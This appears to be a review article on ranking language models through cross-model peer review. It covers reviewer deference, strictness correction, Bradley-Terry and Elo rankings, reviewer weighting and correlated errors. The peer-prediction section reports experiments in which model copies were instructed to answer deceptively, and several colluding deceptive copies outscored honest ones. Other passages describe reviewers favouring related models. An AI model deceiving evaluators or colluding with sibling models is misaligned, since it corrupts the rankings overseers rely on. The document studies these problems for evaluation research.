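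Multiple-choice questions also reward guessing. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that lucky guesses make up about 12% of the right answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. A model that drops a lucky guess loses a right answer but no knowledge. Four peers reversed 22.8% of all right answers on MMLU and 54.8% on GPQA. When the researchers counted only answers that had already survived one wrong peer, those rates fell to 14.7% and 34.4%.

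A long solution gives a reviewer more to check than an answer letter does. The reviewer can find the step where the argument fails and reject the conclusion without having to trust either side. But a long solution also gives the reviewer more to copy, as when Qwen copied the list of primes. Zhang and Shrestha used full solutions and still found strong deference. On questions that the reviewer had first got right by itself and the author had got wrong, the reviewer was still right after reading the author's solution 40% of the time when it was the stronger model and 17% when it was the weaker one. In a check on maths problems, reviewers kept 467 of 468 such correct answers when they reviewed their own solution instead, so reviewing again did not cause the drop.

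That study is the closest to cross-model review, but its models had at most 72 billion parameters and mostly answered without extended reasoning. With reasoning switched on in two maths pairings, Qwen3-8B still ended about three points below its unaided score. It seemed to keep following answers from a stronger model but no longer those from a weaker one. Nobody has run the same comparison on today's leading models.

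Nearly all these studies also measure whether a model changes its own answer, whereas a reviewer in cross-model review usually gives a score or picks a winner. A reviewer may refuse to adopt a wrong answer and still score it highly because the explanation is convincing. If a reviewer is persuaded by a wrong answer while scoring, though, its own solution stays unchanged, so the organiser can still choose that solution.

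## From reviews to a ranking

Suppose models A, B and C each score all three solutions to a problem, including their own, from 1 to 10.

| Reviewer | A's solution | B's solution | C's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6 |

If the organiser averages each column, A comes first with 7.33, B second with 7.00 and C last with 5.33. But A leads only because it gave itself a 10. The averages without self-scores, called peer scores, put B first with 7.00, A second with 6.00 and C last with 5.00.

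### Correcting for strict reviewers

A reviewer's generosity is the average score it gives the other models. In the table, A's generosity is 6, B's is 5.5 and C's is 6.5, even though all three are equally strict. Excluding self-scores, A gets a 6 from both of the other models, B gets a 7 from both and C gets a 5 from both. B's average is the lowest only because it leaves out B's own solution, which is the best of the three.

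Margalit and colleagues found that higher-ranked models gave lower scores to the others, with a correlation of −0.755 between peer score and generosity across 12 models. They suggest that stronger models apply tighter standards. This is plausible, but leaving out self-scores also pushes the correlation in this direction in two ways. The model with the best answers never scores them, so the average score it gives is lower, as with B. A strict reviewer also lowers every model's average except its own, which raises its rank. Both effects are small with 12 models. A one-point difference in quality shifts generosity by only 1/11 of a point, or about 0.09, and a one-point difference in strictness shifts peer score by the same amount. Margalit and colleagues describe the differences in generosity as substantial, so these effects probably explain only a small part of the pattern.

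To separate strictness from quality, an organiser can treat each score as an overall average plus the author's quality plus the reviewer's leniency, and find the values that fit the scores best. When every model has reviewed every other model, the best fit is

leniency = (G + P/(n − 1)) / (1 − 1/(n − 1)²),

where n is the number of models, G is the reviewer's generosity and P is its own peer score, with G and P both measured from the average of all the scores except self-scores. That average is 6 in the table, so B has G = −0.5 and P = 1, and its leniency is (−0.5 + 0.5)/0.75 = 0, as it should be.

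Now suppose that B takes two points off every rival and gives A a 4 and C a 3. B's lead over A grows from one point to two, though no solution has changed. The formula gives B a leniency of −1.33 and A and C +0.67 each, which correctly makes B two points stricter than the others. Adding two points to B's scores restores the original lead. Subtracting each reviewer's average from its scores would be a cruder correction. It would distort even the original table, shrinking B's lead from 1 point to 0.75, because each reviewer's average covers a different set of authors.

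This method assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, although a reviewer may give a 7 easily and almost never give a 10. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model, that drops this assumption. For two neighbouring scores, it sets

log(probability of the higher score / probability of the lower) = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold.

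Each step up the scale has its own threshold, so the step from 9 to 10 can be harder than the step from 6 to 7.

The differences in strictness can be large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 AI judges mark school essays, and the strictest and most lenient were 219 points apart on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On a second set of essays, the judges' spread was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Strictness also changed by up to 133 points between versions of the same model, so an organiser has to estimate it again after every update.

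### Bradley-Terry strengths and Elo ratings

Asking reviewers to choose between two solutions avoids the problem of strictness, because a strict reviewer still has to pick a winner. The organiser then has to turn wins into a ranking. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every author a positive strength. If A's strength is a and B's is b,

probability that A beats B = a / (a + b).

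If A wins 15 of 20 comparisons, the best estimate of this probability is 0.75, so A's estimated strength is three times B's. But twenty comparisons leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for A's win rate runs from about 53% to 89%, which corresponds to strength ratios from about 1.1 to 8.

When there are more than two models, a program looks for the strengths that make the observed results most likely. These strengths can also be used to predict results for pairs that never met. If A is three times as strong as B and B is twice as strong as C, A should beat C in six of seven comparisons.

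Many studies write the same model with logarithms. If s is the natural logarithm of a strength, the probability that A beats B is σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ belongs to A and s₂ to B. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use another scale for the same quantity:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

A strength ratio of 3 to 1 corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or 191 Elo points.

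The usual way to calculate Elo ratings differs from a Bradley-Terry fit, because it updates them after every result:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much each result can change the ratings. With K = 32, if models A and B both start at 1,000 and A wins, A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. Because each update starts from the current ratings, the order of the results affects the final ratings, and recent results tend to count more. This weighting suits chess players, who improve and decline, but a fixed version of an AI model doesn't change, so its early results should count as much as its late ones.

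Margalit and colleagues checked their ranking against Elo ratings, which they computed with K = 32 after turning their reviewers' scores into 254,195 wins, losses and ties. The Spearman correlation between the Elo ranking and the ranking by peer score was 0.755. With 12 models, this means a typical shift of more than two places, although both rankings came from the same reviews. The choice of K may have contributed to the difference. When two models are about equally strong and K is 32, a result loses half its influence on a model's rating after about 15 more matches. Each model had over 40,000 matches, so if the researchers went through them once in sequence, the final ratings mostly reflected the last hundred or so. A Bradley-Terry fit to all the results would have avoided this dependence on the latest matches.

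### Preferences that run in a circle

The Bradley-Terry model rates all AI models on a single scale of strength, but a reviewer's preferences may not fit one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 15 to 5. Each has 20 wins and 20 losses, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same strength and wrongly predicts 10 to 10 for every pair. More comparisons with the same pattern would only reduce the estimated uncertainty around these equal strengths.

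The result is worse when the organiser compares every model with one fixed rival to save calls. If B is the rival, A beats B and C loses to B, so A ranks above C even though C beats A in a direct comparison.

Circles can arise when the models have different strengths, for example if A is clearer than B, B is more complete than C, and C is more accurate than A. They can also arise when every reviewer is consistent. If one reviewer ranks the solutions A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

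In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo was more likely to prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A when the models were closer in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo produced more of these cycles, whatever the gap. Both reviewers are very old, but the pattern matters when models are close in quality, because a small inconsistency can decide their order. An organiser can check for cycles by comparing all the pairs and looking for results that the fitted strengths predict badly. Where cycles appear, reporting a tie or publishing the results pair by pair is more honest than ranking the models.

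### Giving more weight to better authors

So far every reviewer's vote has counted equally. If some reviewers are much better than others, equal votes give the better ones too little influence, but without an answer key the organiser doesn't know which those are. In *PRD*, Li and colleagues estimate how good each reviewer is from the reviews themselves, by assuming that models that write better answers also review better.

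The method starts by giving all reviewers equal weight and calculating each model's win rate, with ties counting as half a win. It then subtracts the lowest win rate from all of them and scales the results so that they add up to 1. These become the reviewers' weights for recalculating the win rates in the next round. The process repeats until the weights stop changing. The table shows the final results for the 80 Vicuna questions.

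| Model | Final win rate | Minus the lowest | Weight as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.802 | 0.512 | 48.8% |
| Claude | 0.685 | 0.395 | 37.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.376 | 0.086 | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.346 | 0.056 | 5.3% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.290 | 0 | 0% |

Two models hold 86.5% of the total weight. Without the subtraction, GPT-4's weight would be 32% and PaLM-2's 12%. The subtraction always gives zero weight to the model whose solutions rank last, even if it reviews well or its solutions are only slightly worse than the rest. In a panel of equally good models, chance would decide which one gets zero weight.

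*PRD* also lets models review their own answers, because leaving those reviews out gave worse results. GPT-4's reviews therefore carried almost half the weight in its own score. It gave itself a win rate of 85.6%, compared with 74.9% from the panel when all reviewers had equal weight.

There is a proof that repeated weighting converges, but it covers a simpler version without the subtraction. *EigenBench* (2025), which has models judge how well one another's behaviour fits a set of values, offers an intuitive interpretation of such weights. If each judge handed its job to the model whose answer it rated highest, a model's weight would be the share of time it spent as judge. These shares can stabilize whether or not the judges evaluate answers well.

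*PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption but searches for the weights instead of deriving them from win rates. Randomly chosen reviewers compare pairs of answers, and a model's score is the sum of the weights of the reviewers that voted for it. The program adjusts the weights to maximize the Pearson correlation between the models' weights and their scores. It then removes the lowest-scoring model from the reviewers and repeats the search. In tests with 15 models from 2023, the process stopped after removing nine.

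A high correlation between weights and scores doesn't guarantee that the ranking is right. Suppose the panel has two camps of two models each, and every reviewer votes for its partner over the other camp. If all the weight goes to the first camp, its models have the highest weights and the highest scores, and the correlation is perfect. Giving all the weight to the second camp also produces a perfect correlation, but with the opposite ranking. Ning and colleagues repeated their search 1,000 times from different starting points and found that the weights settled at stable values, so their panel doesn't seem to have had this problem.

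### Estimating reliability from the verdicts

A statistical model from January 2026 makes it possible to weight reviewers without assuming anything about how well they write. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per reviewer to the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that reviewer k prefers author i to author j = σ(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

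This is the *OSCAR* formula without its terms for position, length and family, where γₖ is again the reviewer's sharpness. If i leads j by 1 on the quality scale, a reviewer with γ = 3 prefers i 95% of the time, one with γ = 1 prefers it 73% of the time, and one with γ = 0.05 prefers it 51% of the time, which is close to chance. A program estimates all the qualities and γ values together. A reviewer whose choices follow the emerging ranking gets a high γ and more influence, while one that seems to choose at random gets a γ near zero. A model can be a reviewer without having written any of the solutions.

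Ignoring these differences can bias the estimates as well as add noise. Suppose A is clearly better than B and B is clearly better than C. One reviewer always picks the better author and another tosses a coin. Averaged over the two, the better author wins 75% of the time in every pair. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce this, because if A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A should beat C by 9 to 1. Its best fit predicts 68% for A against B and for B against C, and 82% for A against C. More data narrows the confidence intervals around these figures without correcting them. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the ordinary model's 95% intervals missed the true value more and more often as the number of comparisons grew, while the new model's intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

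In a test on real data with a panel of six weaker and two stronger reviewers, modelling reviewer reliability raised the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. But the reference was the reliability model's own ranking from the complete data, which gave that model an advantage. On a set of early chatbots, modelling reliability moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude 0.725, with wide and almost identical confidence intervals, so the data don't establish which of the two was better.

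γ measures how well a reviewer agrees with the fitted ranking, so a reviewer with a high γ can still be wrong. The statistical model assumes reviewers make their mistakes independently. If most of them share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the ranking will reflect that bias, and a reviewer without it will appear unreliable. Each reviewer also has only one γ for all subjects, so one that is good at judging code and bad at judging poetry gets an average that fits neither.

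### Whether good authors are good reviewers

*PRD* and *PiCO* depend on the assumption that models that write good answers also review well. The strongest evidence for it is in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025). The paper ranked 15 models once by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a GPT-4 model's, and once by how often their verdicts on pairs of answers agreed with GPT-4o's. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.971 on a set of mostly technical requests and 0.839 on a more open-ended set.

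These figures depend on two choices the researchers made. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard for both rankings, so a model with similar preferences would have done well in both, even if those preferences were poor. They also dropped every pair on which GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the answers, which was 50.7% of the technical set and 58.3% of the other. With those pairs included, the correlation was much lower. The assumption may therefore hold for clear-cut comparisons but fail on close ones, where weights affect the outcome most.

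*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker link when looking at single questions. The study tested 11 models on 21 tasks. Better authors had higher F1 scores as reviewers, and reviewers did better on questions they could answer themselves. But all 11 models approved too many answers. Mistral Large 2, for example, approved a share of answers about 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. On an easy question, such a reviewer usually knows the answer, and it is usually right to approve because the author usually answers correctly. Its knowledge and its accuracy as a reviewer are then correlated even if it never uses that knowledge to judge.

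To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation:

(r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)).

Here r₁ is the correlation between solving a question and judging an answer to it correctly, r₂ is the correlation between solving the question and the author being right, and r₃ is the correlation between judging correctly and the author being right. If r₁ is 0.3 and the other two are 0.5, the result is 0.05/0.75, or about 0.07, so most of the apparent link disappears. Only a weak link remained in the actual tests too. Showing reviewers their own answers raised this correlation by 0.35 on average, but it also makes the quality of the verdict depend on the reviewer's own answer.

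This doesn't directly contradict Liu and colleagues, who asked whether better authors are better reviewers on average. *PRD* relies only on that average relationship. Lin and colleagues asked whether solving a particular question helps a model judge answers to it. But if reviewers do well mainly by approving answers to easy questions, their average performance is weak evidence of how well they judge answers to hard ones.

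There are also clear exceptions. In the *PRD* tests, Claude was the second-best author but the least accurate of the three reviewers whose accuracy Li and colleagues list, at 60.7% against 62.1% for GPT-3.5. Its reviews still had seven times the weight of GPT-3.5's. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) compared seven reviewers on different types of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model overall, was the worst at noticing omissions, while GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, tied for first. The reviewers were only 10 points apart on that test and each was tested on 50 examples, so their exact order is uncertain. In the mixed panel of Xu and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a γ of 0.046, compared with 1.419 for a Qwen model a tenth of its size. The γ values alone don't show whether the larger model judged badly or just had trouble with the instructions.

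Ning and colleagues tested how much weighting by ability helps if the organiser already knows the right order. They used a human ranking of their 15 models to set the weights, giving the best model the most weight and the worst none. The table shows the Spearman correlation with that human ranking.

| Weights | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best authors count most | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
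| All reviewers count equally | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Worst authors count most | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| *PiCO*'s own weights | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Giving more weight to reviews by good authors helped by only 0.01 or 0.02, while favouring bad authors did harm. *PiCO* did far better than weights based on the true order, so its success can't come simply from knowing which models are good authors. It may have done better because its weights are more uneven, which would leave the poor reviewers among these early models with almost no influence.

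The evidence supports removing models that are obviously too weak to review. It gives little reason to weight the current top model's reviews several times more heavily than those of the model just behind it, especially when the models on the panel are similarly strong. It would be better to base the weights on how well each model reviews solutions to a sample of problems with an answer key.

### Three siblings and two outsiders

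Weighting by score can distort the ranking when reviewers are related. Suppose five models write equally good solutions. Three come from the same company and give one another 8 and the two outsiders 7. The outsiders give every model 7.5.

Each sibling receives 8, 8, 7.5 and 7.5, so its peer score is 7.75. Each outsider receives 7, 7, 7 and 7.5, so its peer score is 7.125. The siblings take the first three places, 0.625 points ahead of the outsiders, even though no model scored itself. The half-point favouritism is invented for this example, but many reviewers do favour related models.

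Now the organiser weights each reviewer by its peer score. A sibling's new score is

(2 × 7.75 × 8 + 2 × 7.125 × 7.5) / (2 × 7.75 + 2 × 7.125) = 7.76,

and an outsider's is

(3 × 7.75 × 7 + 7.125 × 7.5) / (3 × 7.75 + 7.125) = 7.12.

The lead grows only slightly, from 0.625 to 0.643, because the weights hardly differ. But if the organiser first subtracts the lowest score, as in *PRD*, the outsiders' weight drops to zero. Only the siblings' votes then count, and the siblings lead by 8 to 7. Further rounds change nothing, since the outsiders remain last and their weight stays at zero.

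The other corrections don't help either. All five reviewers give an average score of 7.5, so none stands out as strict or generous, and the leniency formula even widens the lead to 0.67. The judge-aware model would do worse. In paired comparisons, the siblings always prefer a sibling to an outsider, while the outsiders call every pair a tie. The siblings' verdicts therefore look decisive and consistent, while the outsiders' fair verdicts look random.

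Comparing two models using only reviewers unrelated to both does help. When a sibling is compared with an outsider, the only remaining reviewer is the other outsider, which rates them equally. Excluding siblings only from reviewing one another is not enough, because they would still give the outsiders 7. The siblings would then score 7.5 and the outsiders 7.125.

An organiser can also give some reviewers a fixed weight that the scores can't change. EigenTrust, an older method for rating computers in file-sharing networks, repeatedly reweights ratings much as *PRD* does. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), EigenTrust relies on a set of members trusted in advance to break up groups that vouch for one another. In the example, if an outside reviewer held half of the total weight and gave every model 7.5, the siblings' lead in the *PRD*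 version would fall from 1 point to 0.5. The organiser would need to test that reviewer some other way, such as against an answer key, because otherwise the ranking would still depend on an unexamined opinion.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps a model predict the other answers, whereas all the methods above rely on reviewers to judge which solution is better. The idea comes from economics, where researchers use it to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026) applied it to language models.

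In each round, one author is the source and another is the target. A separate model, the "expert", estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, before and after reading the source's answer. The source receives

log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading).

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the source earns log 3, or 1.10. If the answer misleads the expert and the probability falls to 0.1, the source loses 0.69. Every author serves as source with every other author as target, and the organiser adds up the results. A source that understands the problem should help the expert predict right answers and perhaps also typical mistakes. The expert doesn't need the correct answers, but the organiser needs access to the probabilities the expert assigns.

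Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no author can raise its expected score by being the only one to answer dishonestly. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. The basic proof assumes that all authors and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. A second proof allows their beliefs to differ, but it requires a large panel drawn from a single population and gives only an approximate guarantee. Neither proof covers authors that act together. "Honest" here means that a model reports what it believes, so an honest answer can still be wrong. The proofs also concern models that try to maximise this score, which ordinary chatbots don't, so experiments are needed to show whether the method can rank them.

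The researchers tested it on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects. With the small Mistral 7B as the expert, larger Llama 3.1 models tended to score higher than smaller ones, across the versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The correlation between score and accuracy varied widely by subject. It was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

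A bigger expert can make the results worse. On single answers by models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion. An ordinary reviewer of 7 billion parameters, asked directly for a verdict, reached 0.24. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the two negative values. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert can work out the target's answer on its own, so the source's answer makes little difference. An expert far weaker than the models that wrote the answers has to rely on the source's answer.

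Peer prediction is therefore most promising when the models being compared are much stronger than any reviewer the organiser trusts. In another test, the researchers told some copies of a model to give deceptive answers. When the copies were 5 to 20 times the size of ordinary reviewers, those reviewers did worse than guessing at telling honest copies from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked with an expert less than a hundredth of the copies' size. But the results don't improve smoothly as the expert shrinks. In a comparison of an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and 77% with one of 1.5 billion, but only 44% with one of 3 billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of questions with an answer key.

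The method also depends on which other models are on the panel. In a test with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral 7B as the expert, the honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive. When two or three were deceptive, the deceptive copies scored higher because their answers helped to predict one another. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies scored higher when two copies were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. Honest mistakes shared by several authors could also help to predict one another and raise those authors' scores.

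## How far the panel's verdict agrees with answer keys and people

When several models make the same mistake, no way of combining their reviews will expose it. Measuring how often a panel is wrong requires giving it problems with known answers or having people judge the same solutions. Researchers have done both, mostly to check whether a panel ranks models correctly. Fewer have checked its verdicts on individual answers, and those results are less encouraging.

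### PeerRank and two answer keys

Margalit and colleagues produced their January 2026 ranking without any outside standard. The 12 models wrote the 420 questions themselves, on facts, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice, and the researchers removed no duplicates or bad questions. The top two models almost tied. No developer's models dominated the ranking, and which developer made a model explained only about 7% of the variation in scores. Any two reviewers' scores for the same answers correlated at 0.61 on average. But 12 models can agree on a poor standard, so the researchers also ran the panel on two public tests with answer keys.

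TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. Each model answered 264 of them by picking an option and justifying it in two or three sentences. The other models scored these answers using the same method as in the main ranking. The Pearson correlation between a model's peer score and its share of right answers was 0.904. On 611 medium and hard questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the correlation was 0.873.

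The scores models gave their own answers predicted accuracy much less well, with a correlation of 0.538 on TruthfulQA. Margalit and colleagues conclude that models judge their peers better than they judge themselves, but the comparison doesn't establish this. A peer score averages 11 reviewers, so differences in strictness partly cancel out, while a self-score comes from only one. The better models on this panel also tended to be stricter. If they were as strict with themselves, their self-scores would be too low and the correlation would drop even if no model favoured its own work. A fairer test would compare each self-score with the score from one other model.

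### What 12 models and easy tests allow

With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.69 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.904 and about 0.60 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.873. The interval for self-scores, −0.05 to 0.85, overlaps both. Peer scores were clearly correlated with accuracy, but the intervals are too wide to show how strongly.

The rank correlations were lower, at 0.881 on TruthfulQA and 0.763 on GSM8K. A panel could match either figure without being able to tell the best model from the second best. If a panel correctly divided 12 models into a better six and a worse six, then ordered each half at random, the expected Spearman correlation would be 0.76, about the same as on GSM8K. This is because the difference between the halves' average ranks, 3.5 and 9.5, accounts for 9 of the 11.92 variance in the ranks from 1 to 12. If the panel correctly formed three groups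 of four and ordered each at random, the expected correlation would be about 0.90, slightly above the TruthfulQA figure.

The low figure on GSM8K may be partly due to the test. Even on the hard questions, the models' average error rate was only 6% to 8%. A score of 93% on 611 questions has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the answer key can't reliably rank models this close together. The panel might do better on a test that separated the models more clearly.

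Easy tests also make reviewing easier, because a reviewer that knows the right answer only has to check whether the solution gives it. Both tests have been public since 2021, so the models may have seen the answers in training. The results show that a panel can roughly rank models when most of its reviewers know the answers, but they are weak evidence about problems that most of the panel gets wrong. They also don't validate the main ranking's scores for creative tasks and practical advice, which had no answer key.

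The way Margalit and colleagues present their Elo check is a reason to read their company-led study closely. They write in the abstract that peer scores agree with Elo, and in the discussion that the two rankings are essentially the same, but they mention notable shifts for some models in the method section. The rank correlation between peer scores and Elo was 0.755, lower than the rank correlation between the panel's TruthfulQA ranking and the answer key.

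### Agreement with human rankings

In *PRD* and in the *PiCO* tests by Ning and colleagues, the panel's ranking matched or came close to the human ranking. But the early models in these tests ranged from weak to very strong for the time, which made them easier to rank than today's leading models.

*Auto-Arena* (2024) had models debate each other and a committee of models discuss who had won. Its ranking of nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.917 with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.883 without the committee's discussions. In a ranking of nine, swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect correlation by 0.017, so the gain from discussion was equivalent to about two such swaps.

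Gao and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena as the standard for their six GPT-4o and Claude models. For each question, they chose the order that disagreed with the reviewers' rankings on the fewest pairs, then averaged these orders over the dataset. The table shows the Pearson correlations of this averaged ranking and of a ranking by accuracy with Chatbot Arena's human ranking.

| Questions | Ranking by accuracy | Ranking by the panel |
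|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.319 | 0.941 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 0.311 | 0.907 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.932 | 0.919 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 0.227 | 0.714 |
| Creative writing | no answer key | 0.914 |

The researchers write that the panel matched people's judgments better than accuracy did on every test, but accuracy did slightly better on MMLU. The comparison is also small, since six models make only 15 pairs. The panel ordered 14 of those pairs as people did on both GSM8K and creative writing, 13 on both GPQA and MMLU, and 11 on C-Eval.

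On GSM8K, the panel's ranking can't have matched the answer key closely. If one ranking has a correlation of 0.941 with the human ranking and another has 0.319, the correlation between the two can be at most

0.941 × 0.319 + √((1 − 0.941²)(1 − 0.319²)) = 0.62.

Margalit and colleagues used the same test and found a correlation of 0.873 between the panel and the answer key. Differences in accuracy between six strong models on school maths are mostly noise, which may explain the contrast. The panel and the voters may also both have rewarded something other than correctness, such as a clear explanation. In either case, agreement with people can't replace agreement with an answer key when a wrong answer would do harm.

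In *AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025), 12 open models took turns writing 40 tasks, then answered them all and scored one another. Models that scored better had more influence as reviewers. The rank correlation between the panel's scores and MMLU-Pro scores was 0.78, against 0.61 when one model, gpt-oss-20b, did all the reviewing. For GPQA, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. The paper calls the panel significantly better and more consistent with human judgment, but the gap on GPQA is tiny for 12 models, and both tests use answer keys, not human votes. A perfect match was also unlikely because the panel scored different questions from those in the tests, including creative writing and grammar.

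Loi and colleagues cite an earlier run by eZecute, the company that developed AutoBench, in which the ranking of 33 models had a correlation of 0.87 with the human rankings on Chatbot Arena. A single grader can do at least as well. According to *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025), automatic rankings that often rely on one grading model reach about 0.95. In that study, a question set drawn from real users' prompts always brought the ranking closer to the human one than an older set did.

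### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

A panel can rank models well even if many of its verdicts are wrong. Suppose that model A gives a better answer than model B to 70% of questions, and that the panel picks the better answer 65% of the time, whoever wrote it. A then wins

0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 56%

of the comparisons. Over 420 questions, A will finish ahead about 99% of the time. But someone who uses the panel to choose an answer will still get the worse one 35% of the time.

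This works only if the errors fall equally on both models. Suppose instead that the panel favours B's style. It always picks B when B's answer is better, but picks A only half the time when A's is better. The panel is right in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of comparisons, but A wins only 35% of them, so B will almost certainly finish ahead.

Gao and colleagues compared the panel's ranking of the models on each question with a human ranking. On questions meant to test general ability, the mean correlation was only 0.367, and it was negative on more than a quarter of the questions. These figures understate the panel's accuracy because the researchers used the same overall leaderboard as the human ranking for every question. The best model on the leaderboard doesn't write the best answer every time, so even a panel that judged each answer perfectly would have had a correlation well below 1.

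Awuni and colleagues provide a more direct test, because people judged the same pairs of answers as the panel. On the 266 pairs where two annotators agreed, the panel matched their verdict 57.1% of the time. A rule that ignored the answers and always gave the most common of the three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) would have matched 42.1% of the time.

Two things may have lowered that result. These older models often reversed their verdicts when the order of the answers changed, which turned many pairs into ties, and the human judgments used as the standard were not very reliable either. But the comparison leaves out the pairs on which people disagreed, which were probably harder, and this may have raised the result. A current panel would very likely do better, but its correlation with a leaderboard wouldn't show how much better.

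### Eight reviewers on 1,404 papers

In the largest recent test of a panel's judgment, *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (December 2026), Wei, Mueller and colleagues had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. They compared the models with the recorded human judgments at four stages: the independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, the reviewers' discussion, and the decision by the area chair, a senior researcher who weighs the reviews.

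Individually, the models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, with Kimi K3's agreeing most closely. Combined, the eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, so adding another model often added the same error again.

Even with all eight reviews pooled, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised, so the panel can't replace human reviewers by covering everything they would have mentioned. The share of real faults missed may differ, because some human complaints are mistaken or a matter of taste and, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the main measure gave the models no credit for problems that only they had noticed.

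Discussion did not correct the models' shared errors. The models moved in the same direction through the rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision. Newsroom America reports that reading the other reviews brought their ratings closer together but not closer to the human ratings. Agreement would rise if reviewers deferred to one another, but it also rises when they correct real mistakes, so the important finding is that accuracy did not improve.

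In one example, nine AI models acting as area chairs read AI reviews of a paper and all recommended accepting it, although the conference had rejected it. When they read the human reviews instead, most recommended rejecting it. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. This gap is weaker evidence against the AI reviews than it seems, because the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews. Anyone who read them was more likely to reach the same decision, whether or not it was right.

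The researchers tried six remedies, including making the set of models more diverse, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores, though some may have done one or the other.

### Why eight reviewers can count as fewer than three

A simple formula shows how shared errors shrink a panel. Suppose that each reviewer's score is the true quality of the work plus an error, that all the errors have the same variance v, and that the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of r. The average score of n reviewers then has an error variance of

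v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With k fully independent reviewers, the variance would be v/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Eight reviewers with r = 0.3 therefore count as 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent reviewers. This calculation is an illustration. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* used a different method for its figure of 2.4 to 3.0, which is the number of human reviewers the panel's performance is equivalent to. People's errors are correlated too. If r were 0.1 for people and 0.3 for models, and both made errors of the same size, eight models would be worth about 3.1 people.

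| Correlation of errors | 3 reviewers | 8 reviewers | 12 reviewers | Unlimited reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

As n grows, the effective number of independent reviewers approaches 1/r. With r = 0.3, no panel can count as more than 3.3 independent reviewers, and going from eight to 12 reviewers raises the effective number by 0.2. Keeping eight reviewers and lowering r to 0.1 raises it by more than two.

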